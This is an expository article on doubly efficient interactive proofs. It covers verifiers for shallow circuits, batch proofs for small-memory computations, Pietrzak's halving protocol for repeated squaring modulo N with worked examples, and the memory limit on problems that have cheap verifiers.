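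Directly simulating an algorithm of n^k steps gives a circuit of depth about n^k, so the verifier saves no time for any k above 1. A near-linear verifier would need a circuit of depth about n, so parallelism would have to shorten the computation by a factor of n^(k−1) while keeping the number of gates polynomial. For the weaker goal of a verifier that runs in time n^c, it would be enough if, for a single constant c, every problem in P had log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth n^c, but nobody knows how to build such circuits.

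The circuit must have polynomial size as well as small depth, because the honest prover has to evaluate every gate. Repeated squaring turns any computation with T steps and s memory cells into a circuit of depth only about s·log T. But the table has an entry for every pair of configurations, so the circuit has 2^O(s) gates.

The verifier saves memory on deep circuits because between layers it remembers only the layer number, one point and one claimed value. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that every problem in P has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that uses O(log n) memory cells and sends the prover only its coin tosses. Earlier work had shown that no problem outside P has a proof with such a verifier, so the problems that have one are exactly those in P. However, the verifier's running time is still an unspecified polynomial.

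### Problems without known shallow circuits

The P-complete problems are the standard examples of problems in P with no known circuits of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size. They include circuit evaluation, linear programming, maximum flow, and deciding whether a given fact follows from a list of if-then rules. In another, a party host goes down a list of names and invites each person who has not quarrelled with anyone already invited, and the problem is to decide whether the last person on the list gets an invitation. Each decision may depend on all the earlier ones, and no known method avoids this chain of dependencies. Every problem in P reduces to each of these problems using only logarithmic memory, so the reductions have shallow circuits. A shallow uniform circuit family for any one of these problems would therefore put all of P in NC, which most complexity theorists doubt.

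But a problem without known shallow circuits can still be easy to check. Circuit evaluation, the if-then rules problem and the party list problem all have linear-time algorithms, and linear programming and maximum flow are also easy to check. The hard cases are the problems of simulating an arbitrary program for n^k steps, which are also P-complete for every k above 1.

### Why each layer needs its own pass

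The protocol moves down one layer at a time because the formula for Vᵢ₋₁ involves only the layer directly below. One can substitute the formula into itself to skip layers, but this saves at most a constant factor. A gate depends on 2^j gates j layers down, so a pass that covers j layers has to sum over the labels of those gates and the label of the gate on top, which is 2^j + 1 labels in all. With d/j passes, the total work is proportional to d(2^j + 1)/j. This is 3d for j = 1, 2.5d for j = 2 and 3d for j = 3, and it grows quickly after that.

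A dishonest prover needs only one false step, so a verifier that saved time by checking a random sample of the layers would probably miss it. If the verifier checked a million layers out of 10^12, it would find a single bad one with probability one in a million. Sampling would work if a code spread the error over the whole record, provided that the prover could not change the encoded record after seeing the verifier's questions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that earlier proof systems assume this, by giving the verifier access to either a fixed proof string or several provers who cannot communicate. A single prover who answers by messages can adapt its answers to the questions, and the encoded record is too long for the verifier to receive. In the layered protocol, the only constraint on the prover is that it must justify each claim one layer further down.

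None of this proves that the verifier's time must grow with depth in every protocol, but it still does in later versions of this one. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the protocol to circuits over the complex numbers, where both parties make rounding errors. It changes the encoding, the way two claims are combined into one, and the verifier's checks, which now have to tolerate small errors. The protocol still goes through the circuit layer by layer, and the verifier's time is still polynomial in the depth. The paper's bound on the number of digits the parties need also grows roughly in proportion to the depth.

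Chen and colleagues also identify the factor T as the main overhead of applying the protocol to a T-step computation. They apply the protocol only to short pieces of a computation, and rely on the computation's limited memory to reduce it to those pieces.

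## Computations with small memory

A machine's next step depends only on its input and its memory state, meaning the contents of its S memory cells and its current place in the program. If S is small, the prover can send such states to the verifier. Suppose the prover claims that a machine gets from state A to state B in T steps. It sends the λ − 1 states that the machine passes through at equally spaced times in between. With A and B added at the ends of this list, the original claim follows from λ shorter ones, each of which is that the machine gets from one state on the list to the next in T/λ steps.

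A program might read a million-bit file repeatedly, for 10^12 steps, while keeping a 900-bit running record. Each update depends on the previous one, so there may be no shallow circuit for the computation. With the computation split into λ = 1,000 equal segments, the prover sends the 999 intermediate records, about 900,000 bits in total, and the verifier must check 1,000 claims, each covering 10^9 steps.

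Splitting the computation doesn't save any work by itself. Checking all thousand claims takes as long as running the program, and splitting each of them again only produces more claims. Checking a random sample would probably miss a single false claim, as with the layers of a deep circuit. The verifier has to check all λ claims together with much less work than checking each one separately.

### Batch proofs

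A batch proof is a single proof that k statements are all true, and it takes less work to verify than k separate proofs. The theorem IP = PSPACE already provides one. As Goldreich points out, an algorithm that checks one statement using S cells of memory can check k statements in turn using about S + log k, because it can reuse its cells and only has to keep count. If the verifier takes S^4 steps for one statement, it takes about (S + log k)^4 for all k. When S is 1,000 and k is a million, that is only 8 per cent more steps than for one statement. But the honest prover in these proofs takes exponential time.

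The known batch proofs with efficient provers rely on uniqueness. In the simplest setting, every true statement has exactly one certificate, of m bits, and the prover holds the certificates for all k statements. Sending them takes km bits. *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) gives a protocol for this setting whose communication is polynomial in m but only polylogarithmic in k. Uniqueness helps because there is only one correct list of certificates, so one can count the places where a cheating prover's list differs from it.

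A claim about a long computation usually has no short certificate, so it is proved interactively. The counterpart of a unique certificate is an unambiguous interactive proof, in which at most one reply at each point leaves the prover with a chance of 1/2 or more of convincing the verifier. The sum-check protocol is unambiguous because a prover who sends anything but the true polynomial will probably fail a later check.

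To batch k conversations of this kind, the verifier asks the same random questions in all of them. In each round, the prover computes its k answers but sends only a checksum, a short summary from which one can recover the answers if few of them are wrong.

A batch proof for claims about t-step computations gives a proof for claims about kt-step computations. The prover sends k − 1 intermediate states, which split the computation into k segments of t steps, and the parties batch the claims about these segments. The new proof is also unambiguous, so they can batch it too, and each level of this recursion makes the computation k times longer. With k = n^0.1, thirty levels cover n^3 steps.

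### Three theorems

Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum used this recursion in 2016 to prove that every problem solvable in polynomial time with S < √n memory cells has a doubly efficient interactive proof. In Goldreich's statement of the theorem, for each constant δ > 0 there is a protocol whose verifier takes n + S²·n^δ steps, up to logarithmic factors. With S close to √n, this is about n^(1+δ), which is near-linear in the looser sense. If S is at most n^0.499, setting δ = 0.002 keeps the second term at most n, so the verifier also meets the strict standard.

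The number of rounds does not grow with n, but it grows exponentially with 1/δ. If each of thirty levels multiplied the number of rounds by ten, there would be 10^30 rounds.

This theorem and the one for shallow circuits cover different problems, and nobody knows how to derive either from the other. A computation with little memory may be entirely sequential, and a shallow circuit may need a lot of memory to evaluate. The 2016 theorem also extends to algorithms that toss coins. The verifier tosses the coins and sends the results to the prover, who proves what the algorithm does with those results.

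Berger and colleagues made the batching much more efficient in 2025. In the 2016 protocol, the verifier asks the prover to reveal certain positions in all k conversations, which takes at least k bits. In their protocol, the prover instead uses the shallow-circuit protocol to show that the verifier would accept all the conversations the checksums were computed from.

In both protocols, once the parties have reduced the batch to fewer conversations, the prover has seen all the questions in them and could make up answers to fit. For each of the ℓ rounds, the verifier therefore replays the conversation from that round onwards with fresh questions. In the 2016 protocol, these replays make the conversations ℓ times longer at every reduction. Berger and colleagues reduce this overhead by treating the replays as extra conversations in the batch, then shrinking the batch by a larger factor to make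 up for them.

Batching still multiplies the length of the messages by ℓ, and this limits the recursion. Each level multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n, so there are (log n)^O(i) rounds after i levels. The messages grow by a factor of the number of rounds at each level, so after i levels their length is (log n)^O(i²) times the size of the list of states. This is polynomial in n only while i is at most about √(log n / log log n). Each level multiplies the length of the computation by at most a fixed power of n, so the protocol handles computations of n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps.

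In June 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the range to computations that take n^O(log n) steps and use polynomial space. If the hidden constants are 1 and n is a million, the 2025 limit is about n^2.1 steps and the 2026 limit is about n^20.

| Year | Verifier's time, up to logarithmic factors | Rounds | Longest computations with a verifier polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | n + S²·n^δ, for polynomial T | constant | n^((log n)^c) for a small constant c |
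| 2025 | S²·T^(2δ)·(log n)^O(1/δ²) | (log n)^O(1/δ) | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) |
| 2026 | S²·2^O(√log T) | 2^O(√log T) | n^O(log n) |

The exponent of S is 2 in every row, although the papers' summaries do not always show it. The 2016 paper left the exponent unspecified, but Goldreich reports from correspondence with Reingold and his co-authors that the dependence on S is almost quadratic. The introduction to the 2025 paper has a factor of S times an unspecified power of n, but the formal theorem has S². The 2026 paper first describes the verifier's time as polynomial in S and 2^√(log T), but its formal theorem also has S².

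The last column makes no difference for problems in P, since all three protocols can handle any fixed power of n. The 2026 protocol is still worth following in detail because it is the simplest. It batches the computations themselves instead of interactive proofs about them. It doesn't need to replay anything, because the states of a deterministic computation do not depend on the verifier's questions.

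### Checksums

The protocol works on k claims at a time, each concerning T steps of the same machine. Each claim has a row in a table, which lists the claim's starting state and the states the machine actually reaches from there after T/λ steps, 2T/λ steps, and so on up to T. Because the machine is deterministic, the starting states determine the whole table, even if some of the claims are false. The table contains about kλ states, which is usually too many to send.

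The prover sends checksums of the columns instead. These are meant to be different for any two columns that each differ from the true one in at most d entries. For d = 1, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. For the column 3, 1, 4, 1, these are 9 and 1·3 + 2·1 + 3·4 + 4·1 = 21.

Suppose a dishonest prover sends 11 and 27, which differ from the true sums by 2 and 6. Changing the entry in position i by e changes the two sums by e and i·e, so i must be 3, and the only column with a single changed entry that fits is 3, 1, 6, 1. If the prover sends 11 and 26, i would have to be 5/2, so no such column fits.

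The verifier cannot do this calculation, because it never sees the true column. It is used in the proof of soundness to show that the checksums tie the prover to at most one column near the true one. Chen and colleagues achieve the same for any d with 2d numbers per column, taken from the Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code.

### Proofs of proximity

The other ingredient is a proof of proximity, an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long string. The verifier always accepts a string that has the required property if the prover is honest, and it usually rejects a string that would need changes in more than d places to have the property. Because it reads so little of the string, it may accept one that lacks the property but needs changes in only d or fewer places.

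Rothblum and Rothblum show that, for properties that shallow uniform circuits can test, the number of places read times the number of bits exchanged can be close to the length of the string. For a string of 10^12 bits, this means about a million places read and a million bits exchanged, up to logarithmic factors. Under a cryptographic assumption, no protocol that works for all such properties can do much better. Rothblum and Rothblum published a corrected protocol in June 2026, after Goyal, Hong and Kalai found an error in the 2020 version.

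Berger and colleagues adapted this method to tables, with distance measured in rows. The parties first use the shallow-circuit protocol to turn the property into claims about the table's encoding at certain points. Then they fold the table by splitting it into a top and a bottom half, shuffling the bottom half, and adding random multiples of the two halves together.

Suppose at least d rows would have to change for the claims to hold. The shuffle makes it unlikely that folding combines two of these bad rows, so the folded table has half as many rows but still about d bad ones. With 1,024 rows and d = 32, five foldings leave 32 rows, a large share of them bad. The prover sends all 32, and the verifier checks a few at random. Each checked row combines 32 original rows, so the remaining claim is about a small multiple of 32 rows instead of all 1,024.

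### The four steps

The protocol of Chen and colleagues starts with one claim of T steps but calls itself on batches of other sizes. It handles k claims of T steps as follows.

1. Checksums. The prover computes the true table and sends a checksum of every column.
2. Shorter claims. Any two neighbouring states in a row make a claim of T/λ steps, so the table contains kλ such claims. The parties run the whole protocol on them, but the verifier does not look at the states. It ends up with a test that a shallow circuit can carry out on the table. The true table passes if the prover has been honest, and a table with a false claim in it fails with high probability.
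3. Proof of proximity. The prover shows that the true table matches the checksums and passes the test from step 2, or is at least close to a table that does. What remains is a new test on about k/d of the rows.
4. Fewer claims. The parties run the protocol on the k/d claims that belong to those rows. These claims are still T steps long, and the parties check the new test on their intermediate states at the same time.

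The recursion ends when each claim covers fewer than λ steps. A circuit that checks all the claims in parallel then has depth about λ, so the parties can use the shallow-circuit protocol to verify them. If only a few claims remain but they are still long, the prover sends the table itself, and the parties move directly to the shorter claims.

### Why a false claim fails

Suppose that one of the k claims is false. The verifier checks that the checksums of the outer columns match the starting and ending states in the claims, so the prover has to choose checksums that do. The argument then depends on whether some table matches the prover's checksums and differs from the true table in at most d rows.

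If no such table exists, every table that matches the checksums differs from the true table in more than d rows. The true table is therefore far from having the property the prover must establish in step 3, and the verifier catches the prover in the proof of proximity, without needing step 2.

If such a table exists, there is only one, and the prover committed to it by sending the checksums. Its rows begin and end with the states in the k claims. If all its short claims were true, they would link up to make all k claims of T steps true. But one of the k claims is false, so the table contains a false short claim and fails the test from step 2 with high probability. Every other table that matches the checksums is more than d rows away from the true one, so the true table is again far from having the property, and the proof of proximity catches the prover.

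In both cases the selected rows fail the new test with high probability, so step 4 begins with a false claim about a smaller batch. The errors of the recursive calls add up, so Chen and colleagues make each one small enough to keep the total below any chosen bound.

The prover must send the checksums before the verifier tosses its coins for step 2. Otherwise, the prover could see the coins and then pick a table that happens to pass the test. This early commitment needs no cryptographic assumption, because two different tables that are both near the true one cannot have the same checksums. A verifier that samples the layers of a deep circuit has no such commitment from the prover.

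### The number of branches

Steps 2 and 4 both call the protocol again, so the recursion branches. To count the branches, let T = λ^ρ and let d be about λ. Step 2 divides the length of the claims by λ and multiplies their number by λ. Step 4 divides their number by about λ and doesn't change their length. A branch ends after ρ uses of step 2. At every point, it has used step 4 at most as often as step 2, because otherwise there would be no claims left to remove. The number of possible sequences of steps is the ρ-th Catalan number, which is less than 4^ρ.

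Increasing λ lengthens the lists of states but reduces the number of levels. These two effects balance when λ is about 2^√(log T), which makes ρ equal to √(log T).

For T = 2^60, or about 10^18 steps, a machine that performs a billion steps per second needs more than 36 years. Here λ = 2^√60, or about 215. Eight levels are enough, and the eighth Catalan number is 1,430. With λ = 2, there would be 60 levels and more than 2^100 branches. With λ = 2^30, two levels would be enough, but every row of the table would hold about a billion states.

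The factor 2^√(log T) also grows very slowly. Raising T to the fourth power, from 2^60 to 2^240, only squares the factor, to about 46,000. If T is a fixed power n^k, the factor is n^√(k/log n), and the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. When T = n^(log n), the factor is exactly n, so the verifier's time remains polynomial up to about that point.

None of this makes the protocol practical. The 2^O(√log T) in the theorem is an unspecified power of 215 in the example. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the bound on the verifier's work in a single call already exceeds λ^5·S². With λ = 215, this is more than 2^60 when S exceeds about 1,600, so for larger memories the proven saving applies only to much longer computations.

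### Limits of batching

Another reason Chen and colleagues batched computations directly is that the earlier papers' approach, which used a batch proof for conversations as a ready-made component, would have trouble getting beyond n^O(log n) steps. Even if proving k claims took only twice as much communication as proving one, for every k, each level of the recursion would double the communication, so a polynomial budget would allow about log n levels. The prover can send only polynomially many states at each level, so each level multiplies the length of the computation by at most a fixed power of n, and log n levels reach n^O(log n) steps.

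The same calculation applies to any constant factor above 1. Going further would require a "rate-1" batch proof, whose communication is only 1 + o(1) times that of a single proof. Chen and colleagues expect such a proof to be hard to construct. Their own protocol currently covers only the same range, but extending it would not require a rate-1 batch proof, and they consider it the more promising route.

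There is also evidence that some kinds of statement cannot be batched with an efficient prover and statistical soundness. Bitansky, Kamath and colleagues (2024) prove in *Batch Proofs Are Statistically Hiding* that an NP problem with such a batch proof also has a proof system in which even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about which of a statement's certificates the prover used. This is plausible because a conversation much shorter than k certificates cannot carry much information about most of them.

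Berger and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that some problems in NP have no proof system of this kind. Those problems would then have no such batch proofs either. This objection doesn't apply to statements with a single certificate, because there is then no choice of certificate to hide. The memory states of a deterministic computation are also unique, so the objection doesn't apply to the protocols for small memory. It would apply to computations that can guess, since they can reach the same result by several routes.

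### From S² to S

For polynomial-time computations, the main limit of all three theorems is the factor S². If an algorithm uses n memory cells, this factor alone is n². That is much better than running an algorithm of n³ steps, but no better than running one of n² steps.

For computations that use linear memory, the theorems do achieve the more modest goal, since the verifier's exponent is barely above 2 whether the computation takes n^3 steps or n^100. They do not achieve it for all of P, because an algorithm with a longer running time may also use more memory. If an algorithm takes n^10 steps and uses n^6 cells, S² is n^12, and the verifier could run the algorithm itself in less time. These protocols can save the verifier time only if S is below √T.

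The newer theorems make it possible to check longer computations than the 2016 theorem does, but not computations with more memory, and they are also weaker in one way. Berger and colleagues assume that S is at least n, and Chen and colleagues include the input in the memory state, so both verifiers have a time bound of at least n², however little working memory the algorithm uses. For near-linear verifiers, the 2016 theorem, which is limited to √n cells, is still the strongest of the three.

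Goldreich lists the improvement from S² to S as an open problem, asking whether every problem solvable in polynomial time and linear space has a doubly efficient interactive proof. For inputs of a million bits, a positive answer would raise the memory limit from a thousand cells to about a million, which is roughly the most that any problem with a near-linear verifier can require.

The square comes from the verifier's own calculations, not from sending the states. With λ = n^ε, a list of λ states of n bits each has only n^(1+ε) bits, and in both newer protocols the length of the messages is proportional to S. In the 2026 protocol, the square comes from the proof of proximity. A row of the table has about λS bits, so there are at least 2^(dλS) ways to change d rows. The encoding claims have to rule out all these altered tables at once, so the parties run the shallow-circuit protocol about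 dλS times in parallel to make it unlikely that any altered table goes undetected. In each run, the verifier has to work through a description of the property, which includes the checksums and so also has a length proportional to S. Multiplying the number of runs by the length of the description gives the S².

The square may be avoidable. In the protocol of Berger and colleagues, the verifier sends only coin tosses, and a circuit of polylogarithmic depth can compute its final decision from the conversation. The prover could therefore use the shallow-circuit protocol again to prove that the verifier would accept. The verifier would then need little more time than it takes to read the conversation, which is about n^(1+ε) bits for a polynomial-time computation with n memory cells. On the stated bounds, the answer to Goldreich's question would then be yes, in the looser sense of near-linear.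 But neither of the newer papers contains this conclusion, and the problem remains open until someone writes out the argument and checks it.

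## A long sequential computation that can still be checked

Repeated squaring has a near-linear verifier, although it needs linear memory and has no known shallow circuit. Each step squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number N. Starting from x, T steps give x^(2^T) mod N. With N = 77 and x = 4, the first four results are 16, 25, 9 and 4.

To turn this into a yes-or-no problem, let the input be three numbers N, x and y with n bits in all, where x has no factor in common with N. The question is whether squaring x modulo N repeatedly, T = n^k times, gives y. This problem is in P for every fixed k. The obvious circuit performs the squarings one after another, so the theorem for shallow circuits gives a verifier that takes at least T steps. The algorithm has to store a number as long as N, so the theorems for small memory give a verifier that takes at least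 about n² steps.

### Why squaring seems to be sequential

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed using repeated squaring to delay when a message can be read. The recipient can decrypt the message only after T squarings, and extra computers are little help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The sender has a shortcut, because it chose the prime factors p and q of N. Exponents matter only modulo (p−1)(q−1), which is 60 for N = 77. To find the result of a thousand squarings, the sender computes the remainder of 2^1000 divided by 60, which is 16, and then 4^16 modulo 77, which is 4. Nobody knows a way to avoid the thousand squarings without the factors.

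Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no other shortcut. *The Cost of Statistical Security in Proofs for Repeated Squaring* (Freitag and Komargodski, 2023) cites a partial result by Rotem and Segev, which shows that any algorithm that uses only arithmetic modulo N and needs fewer than T sequential steps can be turned into an algorithm for factoring N. The result doesn't cover algorithms that work on the individual bits of the numbers. Similar beliefs have turned out to be wrong before. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch) mentions a proposal based on computing powers modulo a known prime, which researchers later sped up with many processors. A large quantum computer could also find the shortcut without being told the factors, so repeated squaring would no longer need T sequential steps.

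### Halving the computation

*Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) gives a protocol for checking the result. Suppose T is a power of two and the prover claims that T squarings lead from x to y. Each round has three steps.

1. The prover sends a midpoint μ, which should be the value after T/2 squarings. There are now two claims to check: that T/2 squarings lead from x to μ, and that T/2 squarings lead from μ to y.
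2. The verifier sends a random whole number r between 0 and 2^λ − 1, where λ is a security parameter such as 100.
3. Both parties compute x′ = x^r·μ and y′ = μ^r·y modulo N. The prover must now show that T/2 squarings lead from x′ to y′.

The square of a product is the product of the squares, so if both half-length claims are true, the combined claim is true. After log T rounds, only one squaring remains, and the verifier computes it.

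In the example with N = 77, the prover claims that four squarings lead from 4 back to 4, and sends the midpoint 25. If the verifier picks r = 3, then x′ is 4³·25 = 1,600, or 60 modulo 77, and y′ is 25³·4, or 53. The new claim is that 60^4 = 53 modulo 77, which is true because 60² is 58 and 58² is 53. In the second round, the prover sends 58. If the verifier picks r = 2, the last claim is that 53² = 37, which the verifier confirms.

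### A false midpoint

Now suppose a dishonest prover skips a squaring and claims the result is 9. If it sends the true midpoint, 25, it has to show that squaring 25 twice gives 9, which is false. Combining this false claim with the true one about the first half gives a false claim for every r.

The prover can instead skip the squaring in the first half and send 16 as the midpoint. Two squarings lead from 16 to 9, so the second half is correct and the error is in the first half. With r = 3, x′ is 23 and y′ is 58, so the new claim is that two squarings take 23 to 58. This is false too, because they take 23 to 67 and then back to 23. If the prover sends the true midpoint 67 in the next round and the verifier picks r = 2, the last claim is that 23² = 25. The verifier squares 23, gets 67 and rejects.

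We can find which challenges would have let this prover pass the check by writing every number as a power of 4. These powers repeat every 15 steps, so exponents matter only modulo 15. The false midpoint 16 is 4^2 and the false result 9 is 4^8, so x′ = 4^(r+2) and y′ = 4^(2r+8). Squaring x′ twice multiplies its exponent by four, giving 4r + 8. This equals 2r + 8 modulo 15 only if r is a multiple of 15.

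### The condition on N

Other lies are more likely to succeed. Modulo 77, the number 23 has order 3, meaning that 23³ = 1 and no smaller positive power of 23 is 1. Suppose the prover multiplies both the true result and the true midpoint by 23, claiming a result of 15 and a midpoint of 36. If r = 3, the new claim is that squaring 71 twice gives 64, which is true. The lie succeeds whenever r is a multiple of 3. Boneh and colleagues show that a prover who knows a number of order d can use this trick to deceive the verifier with probability about 1/d.

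Pietrzak's theorem therefore requires N to be the product of two safe primes, which are primes p and q for which (p−1)/2 and (q−1)/2 are also prime. Every square modulo N other than 1 then has an order at least as large as the smaller of (p−1)/2 and (q−1)/2, which is about 2^1022 for a 2,048-bit N with factors of equal length. The theorem also requires that every square modulo N is a power of x, and that 2^λ is no larger than the smaller of (p−1)/2 and (q−1)/2.

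Under these conditions, a prover who starts with a false result succeeds with probability at most 3·log T/2^λ. For λ = 100 and T = 2^40, this is less than one in 10^28. The proof works with exponents, as in the example. A wrong midpoint gives a linear equation for r, which at most one of the 2^λ challenges satisfies. At most two more challenges are bad because they produce an x′ whose powers do not include every square.

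The primes 7 and 11 are safe, but (7 − 1)/2 = 3 and (11 − 1)/2 = 5 are so small that the condition on λ would allow only the challenges 0 and 1. The bound on the error would then be above 1, so the example with N = 77 illustrates the algebra but has no security.

The guarantee is statistical and does not depend on factoring being hard. A prover who knows the factors of N can compute the result faster, but still cannot prove a wrong one.

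### Removing the condition

A verifier who receives N from outside cannot easily check that its factors are safe primes. Block, Holmgren and colleagues avoid this problem in *Time- and Space-Efficient Arguments from Groups of Unknown Order* with a version of the protocol that is statistically sound for any N. It starts with λ copies of the claim, and the midpoints split these into 2λ claims of half the length. The verifier then forms λ new claims, each by multiplying together a random subset of the 2λ claims, chosen by a coin toss for each claim.

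If one of the 2λ claims is false, each new claim is true with probability at most 1/2, by the same argument as in Freivalds's test for matrix products, so all λ new claims are true with probability at most 2^(-λ).

The drawback is longer messages. Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues calculate in *Practical Statistically-Sound Proofs of Exponentiation in any Group* that for λ = 80, T = 2^32 and a 2,048-bit N, the prover sends 655 kilobytes. They reduce this to 74 kilobytes by changing the computation slightly, so that each step raises the number to the power q instead of squaring it, where q is the product of all primes below some bound B.

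The verifier does the last few steps itself. If the prover's result is off by a factor whose order has only small prime divisors, raising the result to the power q several times usually turns that factor into 1, which corrects the error. Factors of very high order can survive these steps, but the random challenges are much more likely to expose them. A single copy of the protocol misses an error whose order has a prime divisor above B with probability below 1/B, so with B = 521, nine copies are enough instead of 80.

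### Time and rounds

In Pietrzak's original protocol, the verifier raises two numbers to a λ-bit power in each round, which takes about 3λ multiplications. For λ = 100 and T = 2^40 squarings, the verifier does about 12,000 multiplications over 40 rounds. At a million multiplications per second, the squarings take almost 13 days and the check takes about a hundredth of a second. The prover sends about 10 kilobytes of midpoints in total.

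For the yes-or-no problem, T is n^k, so log T is k·log n. Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n log n steps, so the verifier needs about 3λk·n·(log n)² steps, which is near-linear in the strict sense for every k. The version by Block and colleagues needs about 2λ² multiplications per round instead of 3λ, but its verifier is also near-linear because λ only has to grow like log log T to keep the error small. Repeated squaring therefore has a doubly efficient interactive proof for every N.

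The honest prover does little work beyond the squarings. It computes the first midpoint on the way to the result, and can assemble later ones from other values it has stored. In the example with N = 77, the second midpoint is 60², where 60 is 4³·25. The prover has already calculated 16 and 9, the squares of 4 and 25, so it can compute this midpoint as 16³·9 = 58. For T = 2^40, Pietrzak estimates that computing all the midpoints takes less than one eight-thousandth of the time the squarings take.

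According to Boneh and colleagues, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which spreads primality tests for enormous numbers over many volunteers' computers, already uses proofs of this type to confirm that each test is correct.

The number of rounds is hard to reduce without more communication or a slower verifier. Freitag and Komargodski prove a limit for recursive protocols like Pietrzak's, in which the prover sends k numbers in each of R rounds. The verifier needs time proportional to T/(k+1)^R, even with parallel processors, unless it can factor N with the help of the conversation. For T = 2^40 and a single round, the prover would have to send about a million numbers to reduce the verifier's work to about a million squarings. The theorem assumes statistical soundness and a verifier that only multiplies and divides the numbers it receives, without looking at their bits.

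### Structure in place of small depth or memory

Repeated squaring shows that a computation can be a long chain of dependent steps and still be quick to check. Evidence that a problem in P is sequential is therefore not enough to prove that it has no doubly efficient interactive proof.

Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, describe a general recipe that includes Pietrzak's protocol. It requires a way to split a claim into a few smaller claims of the same kind, and a way to combine several claims into fewer so that if any original claim is false, at least one combined claim is very likely false too. Every deterministic computation can be split this way, because the prover can send intermediate states. Combining the claims is harder. For an arbitrary machine with limited memory, Chen and colleagues need checksums, proofs of proximity and a branching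 recursion to do it, whereas repeated squaring needs only multiplication.

Pietrzak notes that the protocol works for any step that, like squaring, turns a product of two numbers into the product of their results. Small changes can destroy this property. For example, if each step squares the number and then adds 1, 2 goes to 5 and 3 goes to 10, but 2 × 3 = 6 goes to 37 instead of 5 × 10 = 50. Multiplying two true claims about this computation therefore no longer gives a third true claim.

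The steps of a general machine have the same problem, which even a single AND gate can cause. The gate outputs 0 on both (1,0) and (0,1), so the two outputs add up to 0. But the two inputs add up to (1,1) modulo 2, and on that input the gate outputs 1. The protocol for shallow circuits avoids this problem with its polynomial encodings, but the resources it needs grow with depth.

Structure that makes a computation easy to check can also make it easy to do. Suppose each step triples a number modulo N, starting from x. Claims about this computation combine under addition, but the verifier doesn't need a prover, because the result after T steps is 3^T·x modulo N, which takes only about log T multiplications to compute. Repeated squaring is unusual because its shortcut seems to require the factors of N.

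### Iterating a hash function

A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. Applying one T times is also believed to take T sequential steps, but designers of hash functions try to avoid any simple relation between the hash of a combination of inputs and the hashes of the separate inputs. The prover can still send a midpoint, but the verifier has no efficient way to merge the two resulting claims.

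The best known approach with statistical soundness is to treat the hash function like any other program and use the theorems for small memory. If the strings are as long as the input, the verifier needs about n² steps or more. The delay functions based on iterated hashing that Boneh and colleagues survey instead use general-purpose arguments, which are only computationally sound.

A function called sloth, by Lenstra and Wesolowski, lies between hashing and repeated squaring. It computes square roots modulo a prime, which takes much longer than squaring, so a verifier can check the result faster by working backwards with squares. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this makes checking about 1,000 times faster than computing. But the verifier must still undo every step, so verification time remains proportional to T.

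## Why cheap checking implies small memory

Nobody has proved that any problem in P, including iterated hashing, lacks a doubly efficient interactive proof. The main proven limit concerns memory. Goldreich states a theorem that if a problem has such a proof, some deterministic algorithm solves it in near-linear space. Iterated hashing is well within this limit because it only has to store the current string. But if some problem in P needed n² memory cells, no near-linear verifier could check it.

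### Searching every conversation

A verifier that runs for v steps can send and read at most v bits and toss at most v coins. Its possible conversations therefore form a tree with at most about v forks on any branch. At some forks the prover chooses the next bit, and at others a coin toss determines it. The value of the tree is the best possible prover's chance of making the verifier accept. This value is 1 for a true claim, by completeness, and at most 1/2 for a false one, by soundness. An algorithm that computes the value can therefore decide whether the claim is true.

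Suppose for now that the verifier reveals each coin toss immediately. In a small example, the verifier tosses a, the prover answers with a bit b, and the verifier tosses c. The verifier accepts if a and b are both 1, or if b is 0 and c is 1.

- If a = 1, the answer b = 1 always succeeds, while b = 0 succeeds only when c = 1, which is half the time. The prover takes the better option, so this half of the tree has value 1.
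- If a = 0, the answer b = 1 always fails and b = 0 again succeeds half the time. This half has value 1/2.

The coin a is fair, so the value of the whole tree is the average, 3/4. (In a real protocol the value is never strictly between 1/2 and 1, so this one proves nothing.)

An algorithm can do the same for any tree, taking the maximum where the prover moves and the average where the verifier flips a coin. Without storing the whole tree, it follows one branch to the end, runs the verifier on that conversation to see whether it accepts, then goes back to the last fork and tries the other side. At each fork on the current branch, it stores only which way it went and the value of any side it has already finished. Running the verifier takes at most about v more memory cells, which the algorithm can reuse for the next branch.

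The search is hopelessly slow, since there can be 2^v branches, but the theorem is only about memory.

Storing the values exactly could take too much memory. When j coin flips remain, a value can be any multiple of 1/2^j, so writing it exactly may take j binary digits. On a branch with a million forks, the exact values could need about 5·10^11 digits in all. The algorithm therefore rounds each value to log v + 3 binary digits, which introduces an error of at most 1/(8v). Taking the maximum or average of two values doesn't increase the larger of their errors, so each level adds at most 1/(8v), and the total error after v levels is at most 1/8. The computed value is then at least 7/8 for a true claim and at most 5/8 for a false one, so the algorithm can tell them apart.

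For v = 10^6, this comes to 23 digits per fork, or 23 million digits in all. In general, the search needs about v log v memory cells, which is near-linear in n if v is near-linear in n.

### Coins the prover cannot see

Many verifiers keep their coins secret, as in the test with two networks. A search that lets the prover choose its reply after seeing such a coin would overestimate the prover's chances. If the verifier in the small example doesn't reveal a, then b = 1 succeeds only if a is 1, and b = 0 succeeds only if c is 1. Each answer works half the time, so the value drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

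When the verifier's coins are secret, the tree should contain only the messages. On the verifier's turn, the algorithm runs through every sequence of coin tosses, one at a time. It counts how many would have produced the verifier's messages so far, and how many of those would make the verifier's next bit a 1. The second count divided by the first is the probability of a 1, and the value at this fork is the average of the two branches' values, weighted by their probabilities. At the end of a conversation, the algorithm computes, among the coin sequences that would have produced the verifier's messages, the fraction that make it accept.

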